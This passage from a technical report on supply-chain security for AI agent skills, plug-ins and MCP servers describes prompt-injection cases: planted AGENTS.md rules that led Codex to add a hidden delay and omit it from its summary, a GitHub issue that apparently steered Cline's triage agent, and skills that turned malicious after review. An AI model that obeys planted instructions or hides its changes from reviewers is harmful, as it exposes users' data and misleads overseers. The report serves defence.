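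Li and colleagues required more evidence of a connection. The agent had to be able to see the first skill's output and pass it to the second skill in a form it accepts. They then attacked all 612 chains by planting text where the first skill would read it, using three models in each of three harnesses. On average, the attacks succeeded on 79.2% of the chains within two attempts. The harness again made a large difference. GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% of the chains in OpenClaw and 96.9% in OpenCode.

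In 522 of these chains, a Cisco scanner that checks skills one at a time had labeled at least one skill unsafe. A user who rejected every skill it flagged would have avoided 85% of the chains, but would probably also have rejected many useful skills. In another 84 chains, the scanner had labeled every skill safe.

The table shows more chains per possible pair among popular skills than in the full collection, so finding only 13 chains among popular skills doesn't mean they are safer. The difference may come partly from limits that Li and colleagues set to keep the search manageable. They capped how many links they drew from each output and how many chains they collected, which would exclude more chains in a larger collection.

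A user's risk also depends on how many skills they install and which ones. Someone with 20 skills has 190 pairs. If the skills were chosen at random, the expected number of unsafe pairs would be about 0.0003 at Gandhi and colleagues' rate, 0.004 at Li and colleagues' rate for popular skills, and nearly 8 at Wang and colleagues' estimate. But people don't choose skills at random, and someone who installs a skill for reading email may well want one for sending it. Li and colleagues used such a pair to leak confidential contract figures after a user asked the agent to check the inbox and handle whatever was needed.

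None of the three studies measured which skills people install together. The two findings among 1,587 skills are therefore good evidence that few arbitrary pairs of popular skills have a demonstrable flaw, but weak evidence about the combinations a typical user installs.

### From a code library to an agent

An unsafe chain can also include both ordinary software and agents. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration that the company's security testers reported to OpenAI in July 2025. They built a small program that depended on a malicious code library, then asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to change the program's greeting.

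When the library ran during the task, it wrote an AGENTS.md file, which coding agents read for a project's rules. Codex followed the new rules as if the project's owners had written them. It added a five-minute delay to the program and did not mention the delay when describing the change. The developer had trusted the library to supply code, and running that code allowed it to give the agent instructions.

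OpenAI replied in August 2025 that the attack did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised dependency, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, since the attacker's code was running before the agent became involved. A malicious library could have delayed the program without the agent's help.

The agent does, however, give the attacker a way into the project's own code. Codex worked in an isolated environment with no internet access, but its proposed change was meant to be merged into the project. If a reviewer accepted the change, removing the library later would not remove the delay. The reviewer would also see the change as the agent's work on an ordinary request, with no sign that it came from instructions in a dependency. A real attacker has since tried something similar with the August 2026 npm worm, which left settings files for AI coding tools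 in keyv's repository.

### From a GitHub issue to an npm package

The Cline incident appears to have begun when the text of a GitHub issue reached an agent, and the damage then spread through software. Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers added a separate agent, running Anthropic's Claude, to sort new issues on GitHub. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands while it analyzed the text.

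The agent could read Cline's code but not change it. However, its workflow shared a cache, a store of files that builds reuse to save time, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. The publishing workflow held the tokens needed to release packages. An outsider could therefore influence the agent to alter the cache, and the publishing workflow would use the altered files.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found this flaw and reported it privately on January 1, 2026. His *Clinejection* describes a test on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own access to Claude, in which a suitably worded issue title caused the agent to install and run an outsider's code in every attempt. He worked out the rest of the route from how Cline had set up its workflows. In a later note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stressed that he had not tested on Cline's own repository.

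Someone else did attack Cline's real repository. Cline had not acted on Khan's report, so Khan published his findings on February 9, and the unauthorized release followed eight days later. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the attack began before the article was published. Bargury used an AI agent to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from January 28, 12 days before the article. Its title closely resembled the ones Khan had used in his tests, which were visible to anyone who found his copy of the repository. *AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) describes the article and then the release, which makes it look as if the attacker learned of the flaw from the article.

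The other evidence fits this earlier date. Khan noticed that several of Cline's nightly builds had failed between January 31 and February 3 in a way that matched his published tool for demonstrating cache attacks. Within 30 minutes of his article on February 9, Cline removed the agent and began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all.

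On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, another open-source agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads before Cline marked the version as one to avoid, roughly eight hours after its release. As with LiteLLM, the number of people affected was probably smaller than the number of downloads.

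Accounts differ on how serious this was. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install without asking, because it can run commands and read the whole disk. Cline called it benign, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rated the overall impact low. Bargury thought the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving a point. The harm stayed small because the attacker chose not to publish real malware, which the same token would have allowed.

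One step is still an inference, namely that Cline's agent obeyed the January 28 issue and so gave the attacker a way to the token. When Khan wrote his article, he called the attacker's first step unclear but thought the agent was the most obvious route. Schneider considers the full chain very likely, while noting that Cline's security advisory does not establish every step. The recovered issue makes the chain more likely still, because it shows that someone tried this route on the real repository three days before the builds began to fail.

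### When one agent reads another's work

Researchers have measured much less about how readily one agent accepts another's output. In NVIDIA's demonstration, Codex left a comment in the program asking AI summarizers not to mention the delay, and the summary of the change omitted it. A single demonstration can't show how often this happens. The comment also may not have caused the omission, because the AGENTS.md file contained its own instruction not to mention the delay in summaries.

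The trust-transfer part of SCR-Bench also tests whether a security or review skill makes an agent more willing to accept a harmful installation. Gandhi and colleagues included 401 of these pairs among their risky sets and labeled them by what agents did when the benchmark ran. That number reflects how they assembled the test and is weak evidence of how often agents accept a bad recommendation. The reviewer in these pairs is a skill that the agent itself uses, not a second agent with its own model.

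The experiment by Ding and colleagues comes closest to measuring a rate. Sonnet carried out far more harmful tasks when another model had split them into steps. But the researchers chose tasks that went ahead only with a planner, which favors a large difference, and Sonnet may have complied because each step looked harmless, regardless of who wrote it. An experiment that isolates trust between agents would have to give a model identical text and vary only whether it appears to come from another agent, a user or a web page.

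Developers can find out where one agent's output could reach another. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyzer that reads the source code of agent programs and maps their tools, shared memory and handoffs between agents. In one example, an agent that searches the web can hand its work to a second agent that sends email. Across 5,399 programs, the analyzer found 238 places where untrusted text might reach a powerful tool. The map includes every route a program permits, but developers can't tell from the source code whether an agent would act on the text it receives, because that depends on the model.

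## Pinning content so that it cannot change after review

An audit covers only the copy the auditor examined. An agent that fetches the same skill, page or package a month later may receive something different under the same name or address. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program writes to it. That gap lasts a fraction of a second, whereas a skill can stay in use for months after its only review.

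Even if an auditor carefully reads every linked page, the pages can change before the agent uses them. Pinning, which means accepting only one exact version of a component, is the usual way to ensure that the agent uses the same material the auditor read.

### A harmless page that changed after the scan

In June 2026 the security company AIR published an experiment that exploited this gap. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage that offered to build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following documentation at an address that contained the product's name but belonged to AIR. At first the link led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into the skill registry skills.sh, all rated the skill safe.

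AIR then made the skill look popular. It proposed adding the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills that about 36,000 users had starred. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill appeared under the collection's star count. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page behind the link to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, and AIR says it counted about 26,000 agents this way.

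Nobody outside AIR has confirmed that number, or the company's claims that some of the agents ran on corporate accounts and that it could have taken full control of all of them. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* points out that AIR was launching a marketplace for skills and promoted it at the end of its write-up. The count also depends on how AIR treated repeat runs and researchers' test machines.

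Hoppe (2026), an outside developer, checked other parts of the story in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, tracing the proposal, its review and the skill itself on GitHub. The main file contained no harmful command. It instructed the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative and to handle installation without troubling the user. That would be sensible guidance for new software if the documentation were genuine, and the only thing wrong in the file was the documentation's address. The file was still online on September 23, three months after AIR's report.

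The scanners are also known to be weak, since Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) had already described ways around several of them. But a scanner that followed the link would have done no better before the change, because it would have found Google's own documentation. Checking who owned the address would have been more useful.

A link can also become malicious without the skill's author intending it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found scam redirects at placeholder addresses, which authors use in examples. The addresses appeared in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. Agents have little reason to open a placeholder, so these figures are a poor measure of how many users encountered the scams. The redirects were also cloaked so that only some visitors received them,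 and an auditor who rechecked the links might have seen nothing wrong.

### Cloned skills that became harmful

Real attackers have used the same delay. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026, describes how on July 2 someone copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account with a nearly identical name. By July 5, skills.sh listed installs of the copied skills, whose files still matched the originals. On July 11, the attacker added a harmful instruction to a setup guide, a secondary file that agents were to open only when they needed to install or start Paperclip. Agents that followed the instruction ran a program that sent passwords and access keys to the attacker.

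The operators of skills.sh and GitHub removed the skills on August 2, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. By then the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the group. The number of victims was probably far smaller, because the total counts each skill separately and includes repeat installs, and many agents would never have needed the setup guide. Install counts can also be fake. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues*, a summary of Orca Security's tests, mentions a skills marketplace where anyone could inflate them without logging in.

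Pinning the clean version would have protected early users from the change on July 11, but most users probably installed the skills after that. On July 11, the registry's list of trending skills showed 46,600 installs in 24 hours for six of the skills. Six days at that rate would be about 280,000 installs, a sixth of the final total, and the rate was probably lower before the skills began trending. Anyone who installed the skills after the change and pinned what they found would have pinned the harmful version. The registry could have protected them by serving the July 5 version until someone had reviewed the new one.

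### Tool descriptions that change after approval

An MCP server sends the harness a list of its tools, with a description of each for the model to read. Users typically approve a server once, but the server sends the list again in later sessions and can change it at any time. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with a server that initially offered a tool that told the user a random fact. After the user approved it, the server replaced the tool's description with one that got the agent to leak the user's WhatsApp messages through a second, legitimate server.

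A harness can prevent this by storing a content hash of each tool's name, description and expected inputs when the user approves the tool, and asking for approval again if the hash changes. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) mentions MCPShield, a program that does something similar for MCP server configurations.

A hash of a tool's description doesn't cover what the tool does, so whoever runs a remote server can still change the tool's results. Users who run the server on their own computer can pin its program like any other package.

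### How pinning works

Pinning identifies a component by its contents instead of its name. It relies on a content hash, usually one computed with a method called SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one byte of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody has publicly shown a way to make a second file with the same one. The procedure has four steps:

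1. Resolve the components: list everything the agent will use, including transitive dependencies, and choose one exact version of each.
2. Review those versions and record the content hash of each in a lockfile.
3. When the agent is about to use a component, recompute the hash from the files that actually arrived.
4. If the two hashes differ, refuse to continue.

The first step is to replace a range of acceptable versions with an exact version. In an example from Bhardwaj's paper, a skill for formatting data accepts any version of a file-handling skill from 2.0.0 upward. The lockfile records version 2.1.0 and its hash, so a later release has no effect until someone makes a new lockfile. Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, took a median of only 27 milliseconds to work out the versions for a network of 1,000 skills.

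The paper defines a lockfile as a combination of three things, L = (I, H, M):

- I is the set of components, each a skill paired with one version.
- H gives the SHA-256 hash of each component.
- M is metadata: how the program chose the versions, which abilities the user allows skills to have, when the program made the lockfile, and which version of the program made it.

The set I must also contain an acceptable version of every dependency, have no conflicts between components, and include no skill that needs an ability the user hasn't allowed. The installer then checks that sha256(content(s, v)) = H(s, v) for each skill s in version v.

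How much a hash protects a user depends partly on which files it covers. The paper's description of the hash field mentions only "the skill file", but a skill is a folder. A hash of SKILL.md alone could miss a change to a secondary file such as Paperclip's setup guide, so the hash needs to cover every file in the folder.

SkillFortify also makes its comparison when a user installs a skill, and files can change after that. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a code library wrote new instructions for the agent while the agent was working. samy-blog describes Seal, a small specification under which the harness rehashes every file each time it loads a plug-in, and flags or blocks the plug-in if any file has been changed, added or removed. The harness should then load the same bytes it has just hashed, because if it read the files from disk again, they could have changed in the much shorter time since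 hashing.

The lockfile also needs protection. SkillFortify's lockfile ends with a hash of its list of skills, which Bhardwaj says reveals tampering. The hash would reveal an accidental change or a careless attacker, but anyone who can edit the list can also recompute the hash. Keeping the lockfile in the project's repository, where changes need a second person's approval, makes it harder to change unnoticed.

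### Pinning the charting skill

In the earlier example, a charting skill's main file led an agent through a reference file and a vendor's web page to a package and its dependency. A user could pin most of that chain:

| Item | Can a user pin it? |
|---|---|
| 1. SKILL.md | Yes |
| 2. Bundled reference file | Yes, together with SKILL.md |
| 3. Vendor's documentation page | Only as a saved copy |
| 4. Package | Yes, in a lockfile |
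| 5. The package's dependency | Yes, in the same lockfile |
| Live search results, if the agent uses any | Not usefully |

Pinning items 1 and 2 alone would not have stopped AIR. Its skill could have passed a hash check every day, because AIR changed a page outside the skill and had no need to change the skill's own files. A lockfile that lists only declared dependencies omits such a page, because a link in a paragraph of instructions isn't a declared dependency.

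An auditor can save a linked page's text, review it, add it to the skill's folder and replace the link with a reference to the saved copy. The copy is an ordinary file with a stable hash. Recording the hash of the live page wouldn't work well, because many pages include dates, advertisements or codes that differ on every visit. The hash would keep changing when nothing important had, and users would soon ignore the warnings.

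A saved page also makes the rest of the chain predictable, because it lists the same package every time. An auditor can therefore resolve items 4 and 5 before the agent starts work.

The agent still has to install from the lockfile. npm has one command that installs exactly what the lockfile lists, and a more common one that can add packages and rewrite the lockfile. Documentation usually gives the more common command, and an agent that copies it will bypass the pins unless the harness prevents this.

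A saved copy can leave the agent with outdated instructions if the vendor corrects an error or releases an incompatible new version. If a page turns out to be harmful, taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Zenity warns that the Paperclip attacker's instructions may survive in other repositories and on users' machines. Someone therefore has to keep track of which copies exist and when to replace them.

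Search results can't be pinned in advance, because users want them to be current and the agent writes its queries during the task. Nobody could have saved the blog post about hotel discounts in Berlin before the travel agent found it. A harness can record what the agent read, which helps a later investigation but doesn't prevent the harm.

### Pins that agents did not check

Pinning protects users only if the software checks that the content it receives matches the pin. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, describes a flaw in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents install plug-ins, which are bundles of skills, scripts and settings, from online marketplaces. A marketplace can pin a plug-in to the hash of one reviewed commit. The agents requested that commit but did not check that they had received it.

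They fetched the code with Git, a program that tracks versions of a project. Git can also identify code by the name of a branch, a line of development whose contents change over time, and that name can look exactly like a commit hash. When a request could mean either, Git used the branch. The owner of a plug-in's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported that it had installed the pinned version. In a variant of the flaw, Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but could then write different code to the disk.

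*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) fixes this with one line of code that looks up the commit now on disk and stops if it doesn't match the pin. Package managers such as npm were not vulnerable to this attack, because they compute the hash themselves from the files they download.

A marketplace could not fully fix the flaw because the missing check belonged in the agent. It could have accepted plug-ins only from hosts, such as GitHub, that reject branch names resembling hashes. But that would have excluded hosts the agents officially supported, and it would not have helped Gemini CLI users.

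To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed control of a plug-in's repository, which may not be rare to obtain. AIR says that in earlier research it took over the repositories behind 925 skills, which 134,000 agents were using, though these figures, like the 26,000, are the company's own. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that AIR told the developers about Plugin4Shell in June. Claude Code fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 and Codex in version 0.146.0. When AIR went public, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

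### What plug-in systems do by default

Sources disagree about whether Claude Code plug-ins are pinned. Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that they have neither version pinning nor content hashes, so running the install command again fetches whatever is then on the repository's default branch. AIR and Constantin describe marketplaces that pin every plug-in to a commit. Both accounts may be right if pinning is optional and only some marketplaces use it. Users would then need to check whether their own marketplace pins plug-ins.

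Trent adds that Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default. This made Plugin4Shell more dangerous, because an attacker could replace a plug-in months after it was installed, without the user doing anything. Automatic updates also weaken a pin that works correctly, because the agent installs new code whenever the marketplace moves its pin to a new commit, so the user is relying on the marketplace's review of every update. Trent advises turning automatic updates off wherever the agent doesn't fully verify what it installs.

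Red Hat suggests that plug-in authors direct users to a tagged release instead of the default branch. This is an improvement, but someone can still move a tag to different code unless rules prevent it, as happened with tj-actions. A commit hash is safer if the agent verifies it.

Skill marketplaces can have even weaker controls. According to FAUN.dev, the marketplace Orca tested scanned a skill when its author first published it and again when it reached certain levels of popularity, so a change between those points could go unscanned. Users updated their skills in bulk, with no way to review each one or pin a version. AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026), another summary of the same research, adds that updates came without a changelog or a list of differences. Orca's researchers published harmless skills, altered them through later updates and ran their own code on users' machines.

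### Bad versions, late fixes and waiting periods

A hash confirms that a file is the one somebody chose, so pinning preserves whatever was in a component when it was pinned, including anything harmful. A Linux distribution that recorded the hash of the backdoored xz archive would have received the same backdoored archive every time, and every hash check would have succeeded.

Pinning also delays fixes. If a pinned package has a security flaw, its maintainers can release a fix within hours, but users who pinned the old version don't get it until they update the lockfile. Bagmar and Saraf's tests showed that agents are unlikely to notice the problem by themselves. Red Hat recommends combining pins with a service such as GitHub's Dependabot, which checks for new versions and proposes each update for a person to review.

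Many developers now add a waiting period, so that their tools ignore any release younger than, say, a day. pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript, introduced a setting for this in September 2025. The idea is to let other people discover a malicious release first. How well it works depends on how quickly they do, and the attacks described so far, along with one more from May 2026, give a rough idea:

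| Malicious release | How long until someone caught it |
|---|---|
| Nx Console, an editor extension (May 2026) | About 18 minutes until removal |
| keyv (August 2026) | 43 minutes until a public warning |
| paperclip-ai on PyPI (July 2026) | Within an hour |
| browser-use-headless on PyPI (July 2026) | Under two hours |
| LiteLLM (March 2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes until quarantine |
| axios (March 2026) | About three hours until removal |
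| Altered Paperclip skills (July 2026) | 22 days until removal |
| xz (2024) | About five weeks |
| flatmap-stream, through event-stream (2018) | 46 days |

A one-day wait would probably have protected users from the first six attacks, and extending it to a week would not have stopped any of the other three. The sample is small and includes only detected attacks, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes in the first day.

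Eighteen minutes can still be long enough for serious damage. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that GitHub traced the theft of about 3,800 of its internal repositories to the malicious version of Nx Console. The editor, Visual Studio Code, updates extensions automatically by default, which may be how the malicious version arrived so quickly.

The Paperclip attacker also published the two PyPI packages in the table, which carried versions of the same credential-stealing program. Researchers and an automated Amazon service reported those packages within two hours, while the altered skills stayed up for three weeks. A waiting period works only if someone examines new releases during it, and far more people examine new packages than new versions of skills. Zenity found that recorded downloads of both PyPI packages continued after the reports, until July 26, so an installer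 should also check lists of known malicious packages after the wait is over.

If everyone waited to install new releases, some attacks would take longer to find. Security companies that scan every new release would still catch many of them, but the LiteLLM attack was discovered because someone had installed the new version. Attackers can also adapt by writing code that stays inactive for the first few days, much as the event-stream code did on most computers.

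Waiting is also risky when the new release is a security fix, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong with the old version. ClawdBytes (2026) quotes Mike Riemer, chief technology officer of the software company Ivanti, as saying that attackers work this out within 72 hours. By that estimate, a one-day wait uses up a third of that time, and a seven-day wait leaves users exposed for at least four days. The estimate is one executive's remark rather than a measurement, and Ivanti sells software for managing updates. The risk is also greater for a program that anyone on the internet can contact than for a library deep inside an installation.

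Suppose a malicious release and an unfixed flaw would do equal harm. Waiting a day to install a new release is then worthwhile if the release is more likely to be malicious and caught within that day than to fix a flaw that someone would exploit against this user during the wait. For most routine releases, both chances are tiny and a day's delay does little harm. For an urgent fix to software that attackers are already targeting, the chance of exploitation during the wait can be much larger.

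It therefore makes sense to let urgent fixes through early, but the label "security update" isn't enough to justify an exception, because an attacker can put it on a malicious release. A safer rule is to skip the wait only when an independent vulnerability database lists that exact version as the fix, and to have a person review the changes.

A waiting period also needs a start date that the attacker can't choose. npm and PyPI record when they received each release. But whoever makes a Git commit can set its date, and the Trivy attackers copied old dates onto their forged commits. A tool that trusted those dates would have treated new malware as years old. For skills and plug-ins that come straight from a Git repository, the waiting period should start on the day the tool first detects a new commit.

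## Provenance attestation and what it proves

A content hash lets a user confirm that a file is the one someone pinned, but it doesn't show who made the file or how. This limitation matters most for new versions, which nobody has reviewed or pinned yet. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of the file's origin. Several malicious npm releases carried valid attestations in 2026, so users need to know which facts an attestation establishes.

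### From a signature to a build record

Attestations rely on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key *sk* secret and publishes a matching public key *pk*. To sign a file *m*, the signer's software computes the file's hash H(m) and produces a signature σ = Sign(sk, H(m)). Anyone can then run Verify(pk, H(m), σ), which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed a file with that hash.

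A signature ties a file to a key, but users still have to know whose key it is, because an attacker can create a key in seconds and attach anyone's name to it. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires a signature on every package. PyPI dropped support for similar signatures in 2023, partly because users could not find or verify many of the keys.

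Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces a key that lasts for years with one that lasts for minutes. In an automated build it works as follows:

1. The build software creates a temporary pair of keys. It also asks the build service, such as GitHub Actions, for an identity token, a signed statement of which repository and workflow are running.
2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to that workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
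3. The build software signs the package and discards the private key.
4. A public log records the signature and its time. Verifiers can confirm that the certificate was still valid, and maintainers can look for signatures they didn't make.

Verifiers therefore check a workflow's name instead of recognizing a key. There is no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who obtains the identity token during a build can sign as that workflow.

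A signature on a finished package doesn't show how the package was made. The in-toto framework adds a signed record of each step, with hashes of its input and output files. The project's owner also signs a plan of the expected steps and who may perform them. A verifier checks the records against the plan and confirms that the files leaving one step match those entering the next. This exposes a file that someone swaps between steps, but may miss one that malware swaps while a step is running, as happened at SolarWinds.

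Most attested packages now carry a simpler in-toto statement about the whole build. It contains the package's name and hash and a claim about them, usually in a format from the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework.

SLSA also defines levels of protection for builds. Level 1 requires only a record of how the package was built, which helps people find mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 adds protection against tampering during the build by requiring that no build can alter another or reach the signing key. A newer set of levels covers the source code, including whether anyone reviewed the changes.

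Trusted publishing connects these tools to a package registry. A maintainer gives npm the account, the repository, the workflow file and the name of an environment, which is a group of settings that can restrict when the workflow runs (GitHub, 2025). npm then accepts a release if the build's identity token matches these details. PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and Crates also support the method, according to GitHub. On npm, trusted publishing produces an attestation automatically unless the source repository is private.

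### What a verifier learns about one package

Suppose a maintainer starts the release workflow for the package in the charting example. GitHub's machine builds the package, and Sigstore certifies the temporary key that signs the attestation. npm checks the identity token and publishes the release. When an agent later installs the package, its harness recomputes the hash, checks the signature and log entry, and compares the repository in the attestation with the one it expected.

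Software can easily omit that last comparison. Without it, the check offers little protection, because an attacker can publish an imitation from their own repository with a perfectly valid attestation. If every check succeeds, the verifier can answer some questions but not others:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is this the file that the attestation describes? | Yes, because the hashes match |
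| Where did the source come from? | A particular repository and commit |
| How was it built? | By a particular workflow on a particular build service |
| Who published it? | Someone who could run that workflow or use its identity token |
| Did anyone interfere with the build? | Unknown, unless the service keeps builds isolated |
| Did the maintainers intend to release it? | Unknown |
| Did anyone review the source code? | Unknown without a separate attestation for the source |
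| Are the maintainers honest, and is the code safe? | Unknown |
| Are the package's dependencies sound? | Unknown, since each needs its own checks |

### Valid attestations on malicious releases

AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* explains that legitimate axios releases came through an attested build, while the attacker published the malicious ones by hand with a stolen token. A harness that refused any axios release without an attestation would have stopped the attack.

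A missing attestation is suspicious only if the project normally provides one. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, calls publishing from a maintainer's own computer with a strong personal login the most secure option today, and releases published that way have no attestation from a build service. Tools therefore need to compare each release with the project's earlier ones.

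The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, was harder to catch. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 TanStack packages, all with valid attestations. The releases carried a worm that spread to more than 170 packages. SLSA (2026) explains that the attackers first proposed a change to the project. An automated workflow ran their code with the project's privileges, which let them alter a cache that the release workflow also used. The attack on Cline probably worked in a similar way.

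When the release workflow next ran, code in the altered files copied the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish malware. Attackers running code inside the build had extracted a trusted publishing token, which npm's documentation says "cannot be extracted or reused".

The attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository, its main branch and its usual release workflow. A harness that checked all three against expected values would still have accepted the malware.

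Several reports described the malicious packages as meeting SLSA's level 3. The SLSA project replied that npm's attestations reach only level 2, and that a build service meeting level 3 would have prevented the attack on the cache. The project has an interest in defending its own framework, but its level 3 rules explicitly forbid one build from altering another's cache. Those rules don't protect npm users whose packages come from level 2 builds. Projects on GitHub can reach level 3 by using a shared workflow, but they have to trust whoever maintains it.

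Other evidence could have exposed the attack. Both workflow runs that published malware failed, because a test found a problem after the attackers had used the token. SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. Someone who rebuilt the packages from the same source on a separate machine could also have noticed a difference, if clean builds of TanStack always produce identical files.

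Neither a level 3 build nor a rebuild would have revealed the keyv attack in August, because the malware was already in the source. Requiring a second person to approve each change might have stopped it, unless the attacker could use the stolen GitHub account to turn off the requirement. SLSA's source levels let a project provide signed evidence that this review happened.

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of one package in August, all with valid attestations. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another compromised package with a valid attestation in September.

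Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends filling in the environment name, which many maintainers leave blank. They can then set GitHub to allow publishing only from an approved branch. This would stop an attacker who can create new branches but can't change the approved one. An attacker with full control of the repository could also change the settings.

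### An old name with a new owner

The npm flaw that Zorz reported in October 2026 could allow a valid attestation even when the repository belonged to a stranger. npm identified each trusted repository by the owner's name and the repository's name, so anyone who claimed an abandoned name could produce one just by adding a workflow file with the right filename.

Bloom Security, the company that found the flaw, carried out the whole attack on its own package. Zorz notes that a release published this way has a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. Since that repository has the same name the maintainer gave npm, a user who compared only names would see nothing wrong.

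GitHub's identity token also includes the repository's permanent number, which stays the same when the repository is renamed. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored this number only until the first successful release from that repository, so the exposed packages were ones whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it.

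Before Bloom reported the npm flaw on June 6, GitHub already knew that reused names were a problem. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that identity tokens would include permanent numbers in the field that cloud services use to recognize a workflow, starting with repositories created after June 18. It announced its fix for the npm flaw on October 2. A trusted publishing setup now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. An attacker could still try to claim a name, but only within those 48 hours.

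Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw before the fix. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages, though an exposed package isn't necessarily malicious. Bloom also estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Few people would check the origin of that many packages by hand, so any check has to be automatic and compare permanent numbers as well as names.

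### A fake extension under Anthropic's name

On October 29, 2026, the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, distributed a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* says the copy was labeled Anthropic.claude-code version 2.1.313 and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. It was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

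Anthropic had not published the malicious copy of the extension. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 13, explains that the attacker used a stolen credential to put it directly into the cache from which Cursor serves extensions. Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from a public registry called Open VSX, which never had the malicious copy.

The label misled at least one group of security analysts. On October 30, OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported that someone had compromised the official extension on Open VSX, and suggested that the official publisher's account might have been involved. Cursor's explanation is more credible because Cursor could examine the systems involved, and it attributed the failure to its own marketplace.

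The publisher's name in an extension is ordinary text that anyone can copy. OpenSourceMalware found that the malicious copy differed from the normal extension in only one file, so it would have looked right to most people who opened it. Cursor's software could have caught the change by comparing the extension's hash with that of the copy on Open VSX, or by requiring Anthropic's signature. A signature added by Cursor's marketplace might not have helped, since an attacker who can replace a file in a marketplace may also be able to get the replacement signed there.

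### What exists for skills, plug-ins and MCP servers

Agents' add-ons have fewer of these protections than npm packages do. On August 6, 2026, GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Anysphere (the company behind Cursor) published Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard for packaging skills and MCP servers together. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) reports that Google joined as a core maintainer the same day.

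The Agent Plugins standard covers the format of a plug-in's folder and, according to its official website, leaves distribution, installation and permissions to each harness. A plug-in that one harness checks carefully may therefore get no checks in another. The blog post *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* reports finding no signing, hash pinning or attestation for skill files in Codex 0.147.0's implementation of the standard. A marketplace can still pin a whole plug-in to a commit, but a commit hash doesn't identify who wrote the plug-in.

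Skill authors could use existing software tools. Sigstore can sign any file, so an author could pack a skill's folder into one archive and sign that, covering the scripts and reference files as well as SKILL.md. A skill inside an npm package can have npm's attestation. Few authors have much reason to do this while harnesses don't check, and a harness can't reject unsigned skills while most authors don't sign.

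Signing would also have done little against the Paperclip attacker, who could have used the lookalike account to put valid signatures on the copied skills. It would have protected users only if their software already had a record of which account belonged to the real project.

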